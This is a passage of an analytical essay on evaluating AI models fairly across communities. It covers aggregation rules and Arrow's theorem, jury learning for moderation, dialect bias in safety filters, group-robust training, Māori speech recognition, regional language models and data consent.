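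Taken strictly, the worst-group rule also has odd results. A model that scored 66 with everyone would beat Q, although 90 per cent of users would lose 9 points while the rest gained only 1. A developer could instead set a minimum score for every community, such as 60 points, and choose the model with the best average among those that meet it. That would select Q here and avoid the extremes of both rules, but someone would still have to choose the minimum.

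### What social choice theory rules out

If an evaluation ignores the scores and uses only each community's ranking of the models, majority voting may not produce a winner. Suppose three communities of equal size rank three models as follows: P, Q, R for the first; Q, R, P for the second; and R, P, Q for the third. Two-thirds of people then prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P, so every model loses to one of the others.

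The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that the problem is general. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
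- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count, which reward models tend to reproduce, breaks the second condition, since a third answer can change the winner.

Scores offer a way around Arrow's theorem because they contain more information than rankings. But, as Sorensen and colleagues also mention, one person's 65 may not mean the same as another's. For the average, the differences between scores have to be comparable. Q would overtake P only if each point on C's scale were worth more than 5.4 points on the others'. For the worst-group rule, the levels have to be comparable. P would win under that rule if A and B had marked both models more than 35 points too generously. The conclusions here are fairly robust, but if the models' scores were closer, ordinary differences in how people use a rating scale could decide the winner.

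There is often no need to pick a single winner. If the company can offer P to A and B and Q to C, the average rises to 87.5 and the lowest score is 65. A moderator of a shared forum can't do this, because a comment either stays up or comes down for everyone.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method for such decisions. It makes the choice of judges explicit, and it works in five steps:

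1. Collect individual ratings. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4 by five people, out of 17,280 raters who had described their own gender, race, politics and other characteristics.
2. Train a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy. The model uses the text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past ratings.
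3. Choose the make-up of a jury, for example 12 seats with half for women and a third for Black raters.
4. Draw jurors at random to fit that description, predict their scores and take the average. Repeat this with 100 different juries and use the median result.
5. Report how often the juries disagreed, and find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

The number of seats each group gets can change the decision. Suppose one group would rate a comment 0.8 on average, another would rate it 1.5, and a score of 1 or more counts as toxic. If the second group has three of the 12 seats, the average is 0.975 and the comment stays up, but giving that group a fourth seat raises the average to 1.03 and the comment comes down.

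A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Using only the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual habits reduced it to 0.61. This fits other evidence that demographic groups only weakly predict one person's judgement. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average prediction error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

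Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, these juries changed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters. None of these decisions were applied to a real community.

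Because the jurors are predictions rather than people, they also can't discuss a case, object to the question or change their minds. The method needs private information about raters, such as their politics or sexuality, which could leak. A platform can also blame an unpopular decision on the jury it chose, and if it picks racist jurors, the classifier will be racist too. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of the jury so that people can challenge it, but the platform still decides whether to act on their objections.

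### How many communities are enough?

The moderators could choose among four genders, seven racial categories and four political affiliations, which allows 112 combinations. Adding religion, age and disability would produce thousands. In Gordon and colleagues' test data, only 54 raters were Hispanic, male and conservative. The system does not form a jury if too few raters fit the description.

One answer is to group people by what they think instead of who they are, as OvertonBench does. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* compares the spread of a model's outputs with the spread of human responses, without defining any groups in advance. These methods avoid endless subdivision and reduce the risk of stereotyping. But without group labels, an evaluator might never notice that most of the poorly served people speak the same dialect. It makes sense to use these methods alongside group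 labels, and to stop dividing a group when further division would not change any decision.

People recruited from a community may not share the views of its other members. OvertonBench's participants all spoke English and signed up through an online research platform, so they may differ from people of the same age and party who would never sign up. Community leaders may be no more representative, since an organisation run by older members can misjudge what younger ones want. Selecting participants at random from within the community helps, as does reporting how much its members disagree.

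Paying participants in a pluralistic evaluation can cost very little compared with training a large model. OvertonBench paid its participants $13 an hour, so even if each had taken a full hour, their pay would have come to less than $16,000. Reaching people who are not on online recruitment platforms costs much more, because it takes interpreters, travel and time to build trust, and these are often the people developers know least about.

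### When there is a right answer

Sorensen and colleagues see less need for pluralism in tasks with one correct objective, such as winning a two-player game. Arithmetic and speech transcription are similar. Evaluators can use the same metric for every community on these tasks, but they should still report each community's error rate separately.

Their definition of a correct answer is a little loose. It includes answers that anyone can conclusively verify and answers that an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. Overwhelming majorities have been wrong about matters of fact, so verification should come first.

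Many requests mix the two kinds of task. If a mother asks how much medicine to give her child, the correct dose is a matter of fact. Her community may affect how bluntly the answer should warn her about an overdose and whether it should suggest that she consult her mother-in-law. An evaluator can score the dose against a medical reference and let parents from each community judge the rest.

### A scaling curve that communities choose

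Diaz and Madaio's proposal to put a community's own measure on the vertical axis of a scaling curve could work as follows:

1. Several communities choose tasks, write prompts and agree on what makes an answer good, before anyone trains a model.
2. Researchers train models of the same design on random samples of increasing size from one collection, so that the amount of data changes and the mix does not. They use at least two model sizes and repeat each training run.
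3. Members of each community compare every model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, without knowing which is which.
4. The researchers plot the share of comparisons that each model wins, with one curve per community, beside the ordinary test loss.

A falling curve would be evidence of absolute decline. If the loss improved while a community's curve stayed flat, that would be a metric mismatch. Curves that spread apart would suggest a widening gap, but only roughly, because a win may represent a bigger improvement for one community than for another. Researchers could train a second series of models, adding data only from well-represented writers, to see whether the mix of data affects the curves.

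Collecting the ratings would be affordable. Testing three amounts of data at two model sizes, with three runs of each combination, would require 18 models. Each of five communities would make 400 comparisons per model, giving a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That comes to 36,000 comparisons, compared with the 28,992 ratings OvertonBench collected.

The design has two difficulties that money alone would not solve. First, a model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering questions, so researchers would have to train it further on sample answers, which would reflect the standards of the people who wrote them. Repeating the study with sample answers from different communities would show how much those standards affect the results. Second, people's standards shift as they get used to better models, which is the kind of reason Diaz and Madaio give for why the right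 metric changes over time. Raters should therefore judge the older and newer models in the same session.

Nobody seems to have combined a controlled increase in training data with measures that the communities chose. Diaz and Madaio did not run such a study. Held and colleagues scored varieties of English separately as compute grew, but they chose the metric (loss) themselves. OvertonBench let people judge answers by their own views, but it compared finished products from different companies, which differ in much more than the amount of training data.

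## Would targeted data or local models serve people better?

A developer who wants a model to work better for speakers of a dialect can deliberately collect more of their writing, or give more weight to the examples already in the training set, rather than wait for a larger web crawl. Communities can also build their own models, or adapt someone else's. Experiments support targeted data fairly well, at least for narrow tasks, while local models have a more mixed record.

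### Dialect and image-safety filters

Many image generators use a text filter to block requests for violent or sexual pictures. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested such filters on 4,616 requests in standard American English and on versions of each in African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, blocked 15.6 per cent of the harmless requests in standard English, but 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation system instead let more harmful requests through in Jamaican English, where it caught 25.4 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent in standard English.

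To find the cause, the researchers retrained the kind of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard English and dialect. They kept the total number of requests the same and trained each version ten times. They then scored harmful and harmless requests separately in each of the six varieties, which made 12 groups.

| Share of standard English | Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
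|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 95.04% | 68.17% |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.72% | 84.58% |
| 99.5% | Group-balanced sampling | 98.70% | 90.79% |
| 99.5% | Worst-group training | 98.73% | 91.50% |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.54% |
| One-sixth (equal shares) | Ordinary | 100.00% | 99.95% |

When trained on standard English alone, the filter was right 95 per cent of the time on average but wrong on nearly a third of the requests in its worst group. The gap between dialects and standard English came almost entirely from the filter blocking harmless requests in dialect. Training the filter on equal shares of the six varieties removed this gap.

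Kim and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to collect balanced safety data for marginalised dialects, but their results suggest that developers may not need balanced data. The gap nearly closed when dialect requests made up 1 per cent of the training set, or only about 40 of roughly 4,150 requests, spread across five dialects. This fits Rolf and colleagues' law, under which a group's first examples help it most.

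But this was an easy test because a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote all the dialect versions. A filter could learn that model's version of a dialect from very few examples, whereas real speakers vary much more. At 99.5 per cent standard English, worst-group accuracy also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points, so the apparent benefit of the two special training methods could be chance.

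### Giving rare examples more weight

Ordinary training draws about 0.5 per cent of its examples from a group that supplies 0.5 per cent of the data. Group-balanced sampling draws the same number from each group, on average. Ten of Kim and colleagues' 12 groups consisted of dialect requests, so five-sixths of the examples drawn came from about 20 dialect requests. The model saw each of these roughly a thousand times as often as a standard English request. Group-balanced sampling needs no new data, but a model learns only a limited amount from repeated examples, as the DeepMind researchers found when they rebalanced their image data towards Māori.

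Worst-group training goes further by minimising the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical version for large networks. Each group g has a weight q_g, which changes during training:

new q_g = q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σ_h [q_h × exp(η × L_h)]

Here L_g is the group's current loss, η sets how fast the weights move, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 1, their weights become 0.31 and 0.69, so the next training step favours the second group. (Researchers normally use a much smaller η.)

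At first the method barely helped, because the networks memorised their training examples. Every group then had almost no training loss, so the method had nothing to correct. It worked when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. The table compares the early-stopped version with ordinary training at standard settings.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary → worst-group training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary → worst-group training |
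|---|---|---|
| Telling water birds from land birds | 97.3% → 93.2% | 60.0% → 86.0% |
| Telling blond hair from dark hair | 94.8% → 91.8% | 41.1% → 88.3% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% → 81.4% | 65.7% → 77.7% |

Accuracy for the worst-performing groups rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Even a small fall in the average can affect many people. In the hair-colour data, blond men appeared in less than 1 per cent of the photographs. If they were the worst-performing group, then among 10,000 similar photographs the new method would classify about 40 more photographs of blond men correctly and about 340 more of the other photographs incorrectly. That might be acceptable for a medical test that was failing a small group, but it would be harder to justify for sorting holiday pictures.

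The method can also give extra weight to the wrong group, because a group can have a high loss without being poorly served. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, applied it to speech recognition in several languages. The usual training loss for their recognisers rises with the length of a recording, so the method gave extra weight to Spanish, which had long recordings but was among the best-served languages. The method made results worse for the worst-served language in 7 of 14 tests and raised the average error in all 14.

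The researchers then compared batches of equal duration and stopped any one language from taking nearly all the weight. This version reduced the worst language's error in all 14 tests, by up to 47 per cent. It also improved the average in 13 of them, so helping the worst-served group need not hurt the others.

### A recogniser built by its speakers

Diaz and Madaio argue for smaller, local designs. They borrow the term "non-scalability" from anthropology, where some researchers treat a system's resistance to growth as a merit. A tool made for one place can follow that place's standards, and anyone using it elsewhere has to rethink it. They offer this as a direction to explore and don't test an example.

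Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation that, according to RNZ, belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how the organisation collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days and used them to build its first Māori speech recogniser.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the recogniser's word error rate later fell from 27 to 10 per cent while its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Te Hiku's own specialists chose and checked the recordings. Te Hiku also switched to a newer model design, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. The figures come from Te Hiku's own test set and do not show how a global company's system would perform on the same recordings.

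Those specialists also caught a problem that did not show up in the error rate. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling stays the same. A new version of the recogniser had a lower word error rate but no longer handled this pronunciation reliably. It turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team held back the release, though it was willing to accept another new error that still produced grammatical sentences.

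The team suspected that the dialect problem came from 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, because English words such as "happy" link the "h" sound to the letter h. It then added about 90 hours of regionally diverse Māori speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The dialect problem went away, and the word error rate improved again.

In this documented case, results for a dialect got worse in absolute terms while the average improved, possibly because of other people's data. The cause is uncertain because the team did not retrain the model without the English data and applied two remedies together.

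Some local tools need far less data. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice made from less than eight hours of good recordings. The voice has a word error rate of 6.78 per cent and can run offline. However, imitating one voice is easier than understanding thousands of speakers.

Community involvement does not guarantee that a tool measures the right thing. Watson, Allen and colleagues (2023), two of whom work at Te Hiku, tested a purpose-built Māori pronunciation tool on short formal introductions by 304 people. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of trained markers.

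### Do regional models know their region better?

Most models marketed as local come from companies or national institutes and serve a whole country or region. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models understand local varieties of Chinese. Native speakers wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions used in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In a Singaporean or Malaysian coffee shop, for example, the words for "kick a ball" can mean Milo, a chocolate drink. Some questions had several correct options, and a model had to pick all of them.

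| Model | Singapore | Malaysia | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, 27 billion parameters (Southeast Asian focus) | 36.9% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 36.5% | 60.8% | 69.2% |
| GLM-4, 32 billion | 39.8% | 68.3% | 66.0% |
| SeaLLMs, 7 billion (Southeast Asian focus) | 30.3% | 49.3% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14.4% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.7% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
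| People | 79.5% | 78.1% | 85.6% |

SEA-LION did about as well on Singaporean expressions as Chinese models of similar size, and much worse than GPT-5.1. SeaLLMs easily beat Llama on these expressions, but also on mainland ones, which suggests better Chinese in general more than special knowledge of Southeast Asia. The study shows that a regional label does not guarantee good performance, but with only two regional models, it cannot rule out that better ones would do well.

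Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, which tested older models on questions like those in citizenship and school exams. On Korean questions, the Korean model HyperClovaX scored 71.7 per cent, well behind GPT-4o (87.6) but far ahead of a French model with 123 billion parameters (57.2) and a Chinese one with 72 billion (55.9). On Chinese questions, the Chinese model scored 85.3 per cent and GPT-4o 81.7. A home-grown model can therefore outperform many foreign models and still lose to the strongest one.

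Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, looked at a different question: whether models reach local knowledge more easily through the local language. A plain comparison with English can hide such an advantage, because most models understand English better. The researchers therefore subtracted the language gap on culturally neutral questions:

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local culture) − (local language − English, on neutral questions)

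Each term is an estimated ability, adjusted for question difficulty. Suppose a model's ability is 0.8 lower in Greek than in English on neutral questions, but only 0.1 lower on questions about Greek culture. The knowledge gap is −0.1 − (−0.8) = 0.7. On this scale, a gain of 0.7 raises a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly to about 67 per cent.

The knowledge gap was positive in 98 per cent of the model-language pairs the researchers compared, and it was larger for models from the region concerned.

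| Origin of models | Language | Knowledge gap, models from there | Knowledge gap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (6 models) | Chinese | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| United Arab Emirates (2) | Arabic | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| France (3) | French | 1.05 | 0.75 |

This is consistent with the weak results for regional models on Singaporean expressions. The knowledge gap compares one model's performance in two languages, so a model can have a large gap and still answer fewer questions about a country correctly than a bigger foreign model does. The measure also relies on translated questions being as difficult as the originals. If a proverb or the name of a dish loses its associations in English, some of the gap comes from the translation.

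In four families of general models, larger models tended to benefit more from the local language on cultural questions, although the benefit barely changed with size in one family. The knowledge gap also grew with size overall, but in some families it was largest in mid-sized models. These results weaken the case for small local models, because a larger general model may also make better use of the local language.

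### Adapting a large model

A community can also train a large general model further on its own data. Romanou and colleagues found that models' rankings in individual languages correlate strongly with their overall ranking, so the best general model is often a reasonable starting point.

*The Masked Advantage* includes five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English, while general models on average did worse in the local language or about the same in both. The knowledge gap was 0.32 to 0.44 larger for the Greek and Polish models than for the general models, but 0.16 smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Adaptation may therefore improve a model's command of a language without adding much knowledge of the culture. However, the comparison used an average of general models instead of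 the exact models that developers had adapted. A model that had lost some of its English would also look better on these measures.

In speech recognition, adaptation can work with very little labelled data. Bartelds and colleagues started with models that had already processed over 430,000 hours of speech, then adapted them using one hour of labelled speech per language. With their improved method, the average share of wrong characters was 13 to 24 per cent across five sets of languages. For the worst language in each set, the share was 18 to 72 per cent, so some speakers still got a transcript that was mostly wrong.

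An adapted model also needs new safety tests. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Nordic models they tested, both adapted from Llama 3. The Thai model also scored about 27 points below GPT-4o on Thai questions.

### Consent and control over data

Better coverage of a community can expose it to new risks. A speech recogniser that works well in a minority language makes it easier to caption radio programmes in that language, but also to monitor its speakers' phone calls. Diaz and Madaio say that some marginalised communities do not want anyone to collect their data because of such risks. A low score for such a group isn't by itself a good reason to collect more data from its members.

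Permission also has to cover what happens after the recording. Leoni and colleagues object to companies that take Indigenous data without consent, and note that some Māori knowledge is meant only for particular people. Te Hiku's specialists can remove such material before training. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes a licence that limits use of the data to purposes that benefit Māori. RNZ describes one arrangement in which nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed.

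If these restrictions keep Māori speech out of global companies' training data, Māori who use those companies' products may get worse service. A community body that accepts or refuses a request also decides for members who disagree. Individual consent does not fully solve this, because one person's story can reveal a lot about her relatives. Contributors should also know that deleting a recording from a dataset does not remove what an existing model has learned from it.

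Communities can limit these risks by helping to evaluate models without contributing training data. A community body could keep a private set of recordings, test a company's model on them using its own computers, and publish only the scores, which would show whether the model serves the community.

### What developers, communities and funders could do

A developer could begin with a small, paid collection from each poorly served group, big enough to measure errors reliably, and keep part of it for testing. If a few hundred training examples close most of the gap, there is little reason to collect millions. If they don't, the developer can try balanced sampling before asking for more data, and should check whether this makes results worse for any other group. Te Hiku's practice of holding back a release that performs worse on a dialect would also suit large companies. They would need people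 who can recognise the problem, and Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained in Scoop (2024) that global firms build their tools without proficient Māori speakers.

A community body is better placed to decide which errors are unacceptable and which recordings should stay private. It could negotiate terms that cover later models as well as the first, including the right to inspect results and stop supplying data. It should also consult members who disagree with its leaders, since these decisions affect their speech and stories too. Building a model from scratch makes most sense when no available model handles the language, or when the community cannot accept the terms of those that do.

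Public money can pay for work that a small market will not support. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports the New Zealand government's $13 million grant for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year language technology project. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo's aim of letting smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools, which would spread the cost. Funders could also pay for independent tests that compare local, adapted and global models on the same recordings, and require every project they support to report results by dialect. Without such tests, a government could spend years funding a national model that works less well for its citizens than a foreign one.
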